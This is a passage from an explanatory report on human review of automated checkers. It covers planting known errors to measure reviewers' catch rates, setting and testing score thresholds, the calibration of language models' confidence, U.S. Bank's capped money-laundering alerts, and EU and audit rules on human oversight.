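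Cases with mistakes could still count as satisfactory, so a perfect record does not mean that nothing went wrong. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check. In another, an examiner captured only parts of some text messages, which led to clearer instructions. Some fingerprint tests could also count as satisfactory without producing a print, if the examiner used the right method.

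The test cases were sometimes faulty. One examiner correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine; the quality division had contaminated it. A manager should therefore have a second person check each planted error before counting an unexpected answer against an analyst.

Most supplies cost little, although blood samples cost $28,901 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme also needs at least two full-time staff, and they stress that it needs the support of the examiners and the police. Houston introduced the tests gradually, extending them to more sections between 2015 and 2018. Hundl and colleagues did not measure whether examiners resented the tests, so the gift cards and gradual start are sensible but unproven precautions.

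### Building errors that the checker passes

A manager who plants errors in office work should base them on real errors that the checker missed, such as those found by spot-checks of random items or reported by clients. Becker's second experiment suggests that planting only wrong totals would make analysts better at finding wrong totals but might not help them find forged approvals. The mix of planted errors should therefore match the mix of real misses, as far as that is known.

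People inventing errors to plant can easily forget omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. An audit team could plant a contract without its last amendment or an expense claim without a receipt.

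The team should then run every candidate through the checker and keep only those it fails to flag. If the checker catches 80% of the candidates, as it does with the team's real errors, the manager needs about 500 to end up with 100. Without this step, the planted errors would mostly test whether analysts confirm the checker's flags.

Each planted item also has to look ordinary, with a plausible supplier, date and history, and a file number that does not stand out. A past case with its names and dates changed is usually more convincing than one written from scratch. The people who create the items should not review them, and they need a private register of the items and their correct answers.

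### Choosing how many to plant

Planting errors among the passes makes sense only if analysts open some of those passes. Suppose the imaginary team reads all 9,350, perhaps because escaped errors are very damaging, and the manager adds 100 items with known errors. The 9,450 items then contain 140 errors, so prevalence rises from 0.43% to about 1.5%. At five minutes each, the planted items take just over eight hours to review.

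If analysts catch 62 of the 100, their catch rate is 62%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. At that rate, they would catch about 25 of the 40 real misses and let about 15 through, though the number let through could range from roughly 11 to 19. The manager can also work backwards: if analysts report 25 real errors in the passes and their true catch rate is 62%, the passes must have contained about 40.

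Both calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If planted errors are easier to find, as fictional weapons seem to be, more real errors escape than the manager thinks. Items that analysts judge without the checker can help explain a low score. If analysts catch 62% of planted errors that the checker has passed but 75% of similar errors they judge unaided, trust in the checker is a likely cause of the difference.

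A team that reads only a small sample of the items the checker passes can plant ten errors a week and reach 100 in ten weeks. If real items are marked as passed, the planted ones should be too. An analyst who thinks the checker has flagged an item will search it with more suspicion, so the test would be a poor measure of how much the analyst relies on passes.

A prevalence of 1.5% is probably too low to make analysts much more alert. To reach 10%, the low-prevalence condition in Becker's first experiment, the team would have to plant about 1,000 errors a week and spend 83 hours reviewing them. Bursts would be quick if each item took seconds to review, but at five minutes per item, a burst of 40 would take more than three hours, and the benefit might fade within a few dozen items.

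### Scoring people and giving feedback

One hundred planted errors a week are enough to estimate a team's catch rate that week, but not each analyst's. If 20 analysts share the work, each sees about five. An analyst whose true catch rate is 62% would catch all five about 9% of the time, and could easily catch only two. Reaching 100 planted errors per analyst would take 20 weeks, and judging by the airport data, even that is barely enough for a first indication. Penalizing analysts based on a few weeks of results would be unfair and give them good reason to resent the tests.

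Analysts should know that the team plants errors and what it does with the results, but not which items are planted. Airport screeners know that their employer monitors them this way. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had all consented, yet none reported recognising a planted case. The manager should ask analysts to report any plant they recognise, and leave it out of the score. If analysts recognised ten of the 62 caught errors as plants, the catch rate is 52 out of the other 90, or 58%.

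Feedback should come soon after the analyst's final verdict. After a miss, the screen should show the error and the source that reveals it. After a catch, it should show that the item was planted, so that nobody tries to contact a supplier that doesn't exist. If the analyst objects to a real item, the normal investigation goes ahead. Analysts should never be able to look up whether an item is planted before they judge it, because they might pay less attention if they knew it was real.

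The manager should test responses to false alarms separately, by planting sound items with plausible but mistaken flags. The students in Bahner's study watched for unreported faults and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so catching planted misses is weak evidence that a reviewer will avoid commission errors.

### Removing the planted errors

Analysts who catch 62 planted errors miss another 38, more than twice as many as the 15 real errors they miss. If the team forgot to remove those 38, the test would do more harm than the problem it measures. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official report. Houston kept its invented fingerprints in a local database, and its rules barred test DNA profiles from the national database.

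An office team can do the same with software that releases a batch only after removing every item on the register. Someone should then check that the number of items removed equals the number planted, including any the analysts missed. Planted items should be separate records, so that removing them never alters a client's real file. They also have to stay out of payment systems, the checker's training and reference data, and the counts used to estimate its real error rate.

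## Adjusting the threshold as evidence comes in

When spot-checks and planted errors show that too many errors are escaping, a team can lower the checker's threshold. How far to lower it depends on what the scores mean, which a manager cannot tell from the numbers alone.

### Ranking and calibration

A threshold works only if wrong items usually score higher than sound ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Calibration is a separate property. About 3% of the items that a well-calibrated checker scores at 0.03 are wrong.

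A score can be well calibrated without ranking items well, and vice versa. If the imaginary team's checker gave every item a score of 0.02, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the items are wrong, but any threshold would flag everything or nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a language model that always states its average accuracy. Halving all of a good checker's scores would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking unchanged.

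Discrimination matters more than calibration, because a manager can correct poor calibration by counting errors among past items at each score. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), which compares three sizes of one model, the largest was best at choosing which decisions to hand to people, despite its higher calibration error. Calibration still matters when the manager wants to apply the 0.93% break-even rate from the cost rule directly to the score.

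Calibration can also fail when the share of wrong items changes. Suppose a vendor calibrates its checker on a test set in which half the items are wrong. In the imaginary team's work, where 2% are wrong, the items would keep the same order, but one scored 0.50 would have only about a 2% chance of being wrong, and one scored 0.90 about a 16% chance.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) describes this problem in predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One step in the software assumed that 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases were. With Claude Opus 4.8 reading the cases, the average gap between predicted and actual rates rose from 16 to 46 percentage points, while AUROC barely changed, from 83% to 82%.

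### Language models' stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, the newest being OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They were also overconfident when judging whether someone else's answer was correct, the task in the study closest to a checker's job.

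Newer models' estimates can be even further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but solved only nine (10.3%). It did better on the problems it rated higher, solving four of the 17 rated at 75% or above and five of the other 70. Its AUROC was 71%, so the ratings were useful for deciding what to try first, although nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely.

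A model's stated confidence does not always show which answers are most likely to be right. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen models and found that 13,121 of 15,000 confidence ratings were 90 or higher on a scale of 100. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, the models declined to answer about 27% of the questions they had rated that highly. Asking for a number and asking for a label such as "fairly confident" produced almost unrelated rankings. Agreement among ten repeated answers separated right from wrong about twice as well as stated confidence, even though it looked worse calibrated. A team with enough computing power could therefore test agreement as a score, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

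Stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few round numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that it gave only a dozen or two usable thresholds, while a more finely graded readout from the model gave hundreds. If 1,000 items share one score, a manager who has time to review 400 of them cannot use the score to choose which 400.

Even a rough ranking of verdicts by confidence can save reviewers a lot of work. In *VERDI* (2026), a confidence score for an AI judge flagged 17% to 23% of its verdicts for human review, and these contained 71% to 88% of its errors. The ranking became weaker when the researchers fitted the score on one subject and used it on another.

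A threshold that works for one model may be wrong for the next. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares models that give a probability for each answer. Among answers given a probability of 0.90 or higher, 1.7% were wrong for the best model and 12.8% for the worst. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave less reliable probabilities than the company's previous generation of models. A team should therefore check the threshold again whenever the model behind the checker changes, even if the change is an upgrade.

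### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

If a team has enough known errors, it can set a threshold that limits the share of errors the checker misses, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose it has 99:

1. Run the 99 wrong items through the checker and sort them by score.
2. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.
3. Flag every new item that scores at or above it.

The chance that the checker misses a new error of the same kind is then at most 10%. If the new error and the 99 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank when all 100 are ordered by score. The checker misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, a 10 in 100 chance. Ties can only reduce that chance, because the checker flags items that score exactly at the threshold.

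This applies conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a limit on errors. Saka gives the general rule that, for a miss rate of at most α with n known errors, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1), rounded down.

| Known errors | Miss rate of at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2nd-lowest score | Lowest score | Not possible |
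| 99 | 10th-lowest | 5th-lowest | Lowest |
| 199 | 20th-lowest | 10th-lowest | 2nd-lowest |

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the team might have drawn. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 5% and 17%. A manager who wants more certainty can use the fifth-lowest score, which gives about a 97% chance that the true rate is no higher than 10%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this stricter type of guarantee to limit the error rate among the verdicts an AI judge issues without human help.

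The method does not limit the number of flags. The imaginary team would reach a 10% miss rate at the lowest of its three thresholds, which flags 1,650 items a week and takes 138 hours to review. Saka's software also became more reliable by leaving more cases to people. After tuning, it was 96.8% accurate on the cases it decided by itself, and its wrong decisions were 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it decided only about 16% of all cases. Saka works for a legal-AI company, so a team should check for the same result on its own files before relying on such software.

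### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on new errors being like the old ones. Suppose the imaginary team uses the lower threshold, and a new type of fraud adds 160 errors a week that all score below it. The checker would then miss 180 of 360 errors, or 50%, but the miss rate calculated from the old errors would still be 10%. Fraudsters who learn what the checker flags have an incentive to switch to fraud that it misses.

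A scoring method can fail on errors absent from its training data even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes software that answers questions about company data. Its developers fitted a confidence model using only questions that had an answer. In the test, the software gave 37 answers, 13 of them to questions where it should have asked for clarification. The fitted model did worse at ranking the answers than the hand-written rule it was meant to replace.

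The way a team collects its known errors can also bias the threshold. Flags that analysts have confirmed are the most convenient source, but those errors all scored above the current threshold. If the imaginary team set its new threshold at the tenth-lowest score among 99 of them, the threshold would rise. The checker now catches 80% of errors, and the new threshold would catch about 90% of those, or 72% of the total, so the miss rate would be about 28% instead of the intended 10%. Planted errors chosen because the checker passed them would make the threshold too low, since they all scored below the current one.

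A fair set needs errors from both the flags and the passes, in the proportions in which they naturally occur. For the imaginary team, about 20 of the 99 errors would have to come from the passes. If 0.43% of passes contain errors, the reviewer would have to read about 4,600 randomly chosen passes to find 20. At 100 passes a week, that would take nearly 11 months, or longer if the reviewer misses some errors. By then, the oldest errors may no longer resemble the new ones.

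A checker can also meet an overall limit while missing every error of one type. If nine of the 99 known errors are forgeries and they have the nine lowest scores, a checker with its threshold at the tenth-lowest score would miss all nine and still meet the 10% limit. A manager who is especially worried about forgeries needs a separate set of known forgeries and a separate threshold for the items where they could occur.

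### Testing above and below the line

Banks test thresholds more directly in the software they use to look for money laundering. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (CBUAE, 2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, describes raising and lowering a rule's threshold in a test environment and measuring the results. In below-the-line testing, investigators review items that the current threshold (the "line") just fails to flag. In above-the-line testing, they review items that it only just flags, to see whether those are worth the time.

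Suppose that each week, the imaginary team randomly samples 100 of its 400 highest-scoring passes. Over four weeks, a reviewer finds 12 errors in the 400 sampled items, an error rate of 3% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. Even the lower end is above the 0.93% break-even rate, so the team should lower the threshold enough to flag passes in this group.

Lowering the threshold would add 400 flags and 33 hours of review a week. If analysts catch 90% of the 12 errors expected each week, they would save about 108 hours of later work. The case for lowering it is weaker if errors just below the current threshold are harder to spot. If analysts catch only 50%, the error rate needed to break even is 1.7%, which is below the 3% estimate but within its interval.

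The team can then test the next band down. If it reads the next 600 passes and finds eight errors, the rate is 1.3%, with an interval of 0.6% to 2.6%. Lowering the threshold again would probably save time, but the team would need a larger sample to be sure.

Small samples can lead a team to keep moving the threshold for no reason. If the true error rate just below the threshold is 0.5%, which is too low to justify review, a sample of 100 would still contain at least one error about 39% of the time. The estimated rate would then be 1% or more, and a manager who acted on it would lower the threshold by mistake.

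Raising the threshold would be a mistake, even if analysts complain that about 11 in 12 of the team's 350 lowest-scoring flags are false alarms. As calculated earlier, 8.6% of these flags catch real errors, which is far above the break-even rate.

Neither test replaces the random sample of all items the checker passed, because the checker may score a new type of error far below the threshold.

### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

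U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-the-line tests for about five years and did not act on the results. Its parent company admitted this in a 2018 settlement with federal prosecutors. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York quotes internal memos and minutes, which makes the account unusually detailed.

The bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. One part scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of flagging everything above a given level of risk. Even as the bank grew, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also used 22 rules to look for suspicious patterns and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most.

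Staffing largely determined these limits. For much of the period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

To test the thresholds, investigators reviewed samples of alerts just below them and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks must send to the authorities.

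| Test | Items reviewed | Share found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2009 | 47 items less than 10% outside the threshold | 17 items (36%) |
| Year to November 2011 | Samples for four rules | 30% to 80%, depending on the rule |
| Consultant's review, about 2014 | 68 accounts that rules flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits | 26 accounts (38%) |

The 2009 memo reports its result as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, reports an average of 50% for the year to November 2011. The consultant's review classed activity as "suspicious" if the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for it.

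Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012, it stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation had looked at a small sample, in which fewer than half did so. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it was not addressing. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's regulator might ask to see them.

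A new head of anti-money-laundering ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a score threshold, but chose one that would produce roughly the same 500 alerts a month. A regulator who saw only the new threshold might have thought the bank had based it on risk.

The bank later re-examined six-month periods of past transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. The full review also included money transfers the bank had failed to monitor and customers it had failed to identify as high-risk. It produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That rate is much lower than in the bank's tests, perhaps because the tests sampled only items close to the threshold.

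The U.S. Attorney's Office announced a $528 million penalty against U.S. Bancorp, including $75 million for the bank's main regulator, the OCC (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, 2018). FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million more if the parent company paid the prosecutors in full. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the total across four authorities at $613 million (*U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions*, 2018). The penalties also covered failures unrelated to alert limits. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

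The case limits the earlier advice to review the highest-scoring items when staff hours run out. That may be the best use of one week's fixed hours, but FinCEN had already told banks that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing. A team with a legal duty to report has to hire enough people to review what its tests show is suspicious.

### Who may move the threshold

Analysts see which flags waste their time, which is a reason to let them adjust the threshold, though experiments suggest that people do this only moderately well. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues) describes earlier work by Lehto and colleagues in which people who set their own thresholds did nearly as well as those with an automatic, optimal setting, but moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

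Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments on a simulated quality-control task. The first used 72 engineering students, who knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of mistake. In both experiments, participants chose thresholds some way from the best one. They came closest when the screen showed how likely a fault was after each signal, instead of how often the system detected faults and raised false alarms.

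A manager can apply this finding to the settings screen. For the imaginary team's lower threshold, "one in nine flags is wrong, and so is one in 418 passes" would probably be more useful than "90% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate", although both describe the same setting.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot find the right setting. Users react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need. An analyst sees every false alarm in the queue but almost none of the misses, so raising the threshold seems like the way to reduce the errors they see each day.

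Some professionals do not want to adjust the threshold themselves. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a test of AI that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Four of the eight participants wanted a higher threshold, saying that deleting false marks took too long, and one wanted a lower threshold. But six opposed a slider that would let users change it. The researchers suggest offering two or three approved settings instead.

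Supervisors can see test results and the cost of escaped errors, but they also have budgets to meet, as U.S. Bank's managers did. Vendors know how the software works but do not bear the cost of its misses. One way to divide the authority is this:

| Person | May do alone | Needs approval for |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Send any passed item to review | Changing the threshold |
| Supervisor | Lower the threshold after a test | Raising it or stopping the tests |
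| Vendor | Recommend a setting | Any update that changes the scores |

Approval should come from someone who is not responsible for the review team's budget, so that it is harder to reduce the workload by hiding errors. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

### Whether adjustment keeps analysts checking

Very little direct evidence shows that an adjustable threshold itself keeps analysts checking. Botzer and colleagues measured how well people chose a setting, but not whether they kept examining what the system had passed. They also describe a study by Lawrence and colleagues in which people who could adjust a forecasting system were more satisfied with it but did no better overall, because some chose poor models. A similar feeling of control could make analysts trust a checker more and review less of what it passes.

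The closest support for the idea that adjusting a threshold keeps analysts alert comes from Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations, in which people noticed more failures when an automated routine's reliability kept changing. But the reliability changed every ten minutes, and the participants had no control over it. A threshold that moves once a quarter provides much less variation. The sound reason to adjust a threshold is that it sends more of the right items to people. A manager who also hopes to make analysts more alert should measure their catch rate before and after the change.

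### Records of a change

The CBUAE guidance requires institutions to document their detection rules and the assumptions and thresholds behind them. U.S. Bank, by contrast, kept no minutes of the meetings that set the fixed number of alerts, and the minutes on its rules did not explain the caps. Its review of the SearchSpace software was also a formality. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the assessment and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that the signature did not amount to validating anything.

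A useful record lets someone outside the team repeat the reasoning. For the imaginary team's change, it could read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Lower the threshold to flag about 400 more items a week; old and new scores; checker version |
| Evidence | 12 errors in 400 items, drawn at random over four weeks from just below the line |
| Break-even rate | 0.93%, assuming five-minute reviews, a 90% catch rate and ten hours lost per escaped error |
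| Expected result | 33 more review hours and about 11 more corrected errors a week |
| Staffing | Hours available, and any flags the team will have to leave unread |
| People | Who proposed the change, who reviewed the sample and who approved it |
| Next review | After four weeks |

The team should write down the result it expects before making the change, so that it can compare the outcome with it. Reviewing 1,600 extra flags over four weeks takes about 133 hours. Each confirmed error saves ten hours, so analysts need to confirm at least 14 errors among those flags for the change to save more time than it takes. The team expects about 43. If analysts confirm only ten, then before raising the threshold again, the manager should find out whether the sample was misleading or the analysts are missing errors.

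The software should also store the score of every item, including items that passed, and the threshold in use that day. If someone finds an error a year later, the team can tell whether a different threshold would have caught it.

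## Judging whether human review still works as a safeguard

Internal auditors, regulators and clients often have to decide whether the claim that "a person reviews it" is true in practice, but they rarely see the reviews. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, organisations that have to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who should be checking, but someone outside the team needs its records to find out whether they are, and most of those records can be interpreted in more than one way.

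### Six records to ask for

| Record | What to ask for | Possible sign of absent review | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the checker | Separate rates for flags and passes, by analyst and checker version | A rise with no change to the checker | The work became easier |
| Time per item | The full spread of times, and whether the analyst opened the source | Many reviews too short to open the source | The screen already shows the source |
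| Overrides | Flags dismissed, passes marked wrong, and how many of these decisions were right | No pass marked wrong for months | The checker misses very little |
| Planted errors | Number planted and caught each month, by type | A falling catch rate | The newer ones are harder |
| Elusion rate | Sample size, errors found, and whether the reviewer worked blind | More errors among reviewed passes | Chance, if the sample was small |
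| Threshold changes | Dates, test results, and who approved each change | A higher threshold while staff were short | A test showed that the lowest-scoring flags were not worth reading |

A single agreement rate for all items hides the difference between flags and passes. The imaginary team's analysts confirm only 144 of 650 flags (22%) because most are false alarms, so 99% agreement on flags would suggest that they were accepting flags without checking them. On passes, agreement would be 99.6% even if the analysts caught every miss.

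The overall rate does limit how many of the checker's mistakes analysts can have corrected, because they have to disagree with the checker to correct one:

catch rate ≤ share of items on which analysts disagree ÷ share of items on which the checker is wrong

The imaginary team's checker is wrong about 530 items in 10,000. If analysts disagreed with it on only 100 of the 10,000, they corrected at most 19% of its mistakes. The calculation needs a recent accuracy figure from an independent test. If a vendor counts every unchallenged pass as correct, its accuracy figure will be too high, and so will the calculated maximum.

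Average review times can mislead too. An average of about two minutes could mean two minutes on every item, or five minutes on a third of them and a few seconds on the rest. Even a normal review time does not prove that the reviewer read carefully, as Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment showed.

An outsider should also ask about tests the team has stopped running. The team may have stopped them because they found too many problems, as U.S. Bank did.

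### A quarter with 99% agreement

Suppose escaped errors are so damaging that the imaginary team reads every item, including the passes. At the start of a quarter, it installs a new version of its checker, with a screen that shows source passages beside each item. Its next report contains these figures:

| | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Flags | 8,450 | 3,250 |
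| Flags that analysts confirmed | 1,872 | 2,223 |
| Passes that analysts marked wrong | 364 | 91 |
| Agreement with the checker | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Average time per item | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The manager credits the new version. It raises fewer false alarms for analysts to dismiss, and its new screen saves them time. If the manager is right, the checker missed 130 errors in the quarter and analysts caught 91 of them, the same 70% as before.

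But the report would look the same if analysts had started reading only one in three of the items the checker passed and approving the rest unread. They would then catch only about 23% of the checker's misses, so their 91 catches would imply 390 misses in total.

| | Better checker, same review | Analysts skip two passes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker missed | 130 | 390 |
| Misses that analysts caught | 91 | 91 |
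| Escaped errors among the passes | 39 | 299 |
| Expected catches out of 100 planted errors | 70 | 23 |
| Errors expected in a blind sample of 1,000 reviewed passes | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The spread of review times might show whether human review still works, unless analysts leave files open for a while before passing them. Planted errors are harder to get around. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the test would clearly distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 23%. Reviewing all 100 would take analysts about eight hours at most.

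The blind sample would take 83 hours and be less decisive. Even if analysts were skipping most passes, the sample would contain at most one error nearly a third of the time.

Planted errors measure reviewers' attention only while the test is running. If the team planted none last quarter, a test that starts after the auditor arrives is weak evidence about work the team has already delivered. A client worried about that work needs a larger blind sample. A sample of 3,000 reviewed passes would contain, on average, about one error if the checker had improved and seven if analysts had been skipping reviews.

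Using both tests can reveal another reason analysts miss errors. If they catch 70 planted errors but the blind sample still contains many real ones, they are probably reading carefully but failing to recognise a new kind of error. They may need training or better sources rather than closer supervision.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts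 on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and specifies no test for the people overseeing the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A client who wants to compare this year's reviews with last year's should ask for a longer period in the contract.

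These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable after delays to technical standards and national supervision. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Many checkers will still fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from public benefits, credit, insurance and emergency calls. A tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, scrutiny or refusal. A tool that checks whether health insurance claims are valid is not high-risk under the insurance heading.

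According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, financial services tools used mainly to detect fraud do not count as high-risk, and anti-money-laundering tools usually do not either. A benefits officer's tool may therefore have to meet Article 14 while a bank investigator's does not. An outsider should check whether a tool counts as high-risk before treating Article 14 as a protection.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls workload, staffing and much of the training. They argue that that organisation's duties should be read to include awareness too. They also see a considerable risk that providers will simply issue a notice about automation bias. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect such a notice to help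 much.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because a person could have made the same mistake for another reason. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, instructions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps are weak evidence by themselves, as the example above shows. An organisation that regularly plants errors would already have many decisions with known answers, which the experts lack.

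British public bodies may face a challenge under older law. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) suggests that an official who follows a computer's prompt without reflection could unlawfully give up their own discretion, and that one who relies on it without learning enough about the facts could breach the duty to inquire. Courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote.

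### What audit standards require and what firms measure

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that many countries use. Its *Addressing Risk of Overreliance on Technology* (2025) helps auditors deal with overreliance on their own tools and on information from a client's systems. It is non-authoritative, so it adds nothing to the binding standards.

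In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly to reflect new technology. It aims to issue final versions in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026). The board is also producing four guides on applying its existing quality standards to AI tools. ISCA's *International News*, from Singapore's accountancy body, lists the first as published in November 2026. The IAASB expects the guide on monitoring deployed AI tools to come out in July or August 2027.

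The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, but they were still developing ways to monitor how much auditors used the tools and how the tools affected audit quality. The regulator found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", as quoted in caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025).

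Testing a tool before release shows what it can do, but not how often auditors catch its mistakes in a real audit, so a client who asked one of these firms for its test results in 2025 would not have learned the catch rate. Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations on the forms they used to approve it, though others covered limitations in training or guidance. The review did not set minimum requirements, and the firms may have improved their monitoring since.

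The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines a "human in the loop" as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime". An auditor who approves everything unread could fit that definition, but the guidance warns that automation bias can lead people to make poor decisions when an AI system needs their approval. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the guidance also expects reviewers to be sceptical, alert to automation bias and competent to find errors.

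The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) leaves the amount of human review to professional judgement. One commentator told ICAEW they were disappointed that the guidance confines automation bias to a single paragraph on page 35.

The web version of the guidance is labelled at the top as text that an AI tool converted from a PDF and no human has verified. Clients could ask for equally plain labels on the work they receive.

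A signature alone does not show that review works. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, treat a responsible signatory as a requirement of the work rather than as evidence of better judgement. They warn that compulsory verification can become a formality. They propose that accountants record their own estimate, compare the AI's output with its sources, and sign a statement of which advice they accepted and why. This would give auditors much better records, but they have not tested whether it improves accountants' judgement.

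### What banks and anti-fraud bodies say

Banks have begun to discuss complacent review openly but have published little about how often it happens. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety measures. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), lack of skills (21%) and "shadow AI" (17%), which usually means AI tools that staff use without approval. The survey collected opinions about risk and did not count missed errors.

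The article comes closest to describing actual practice when it quotes Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut. Hildebrand said AI output had become so good that it seemed to understand things better than people do. Hildebrand could see how verification "doesn't happen like it should", but gave no figures and described no particular failure.

The remedies in the article are advice. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests that companies:

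- plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the team
- study the errors that reviewers missed
- compare reviewers' confidence with their accuracy
- rotate the work between teams
- appoint a weekly "AI skeptic"
- bring in outside experts from time to time.

The article names no bank that has adopted these measures. The experiments and airport data described earlier support planted errors as a way to measure attention, but they did not test rotation or a weekly sceptic. Coney treats high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency, but it could equally mean that the reviewer lacks the skill to find the errors.

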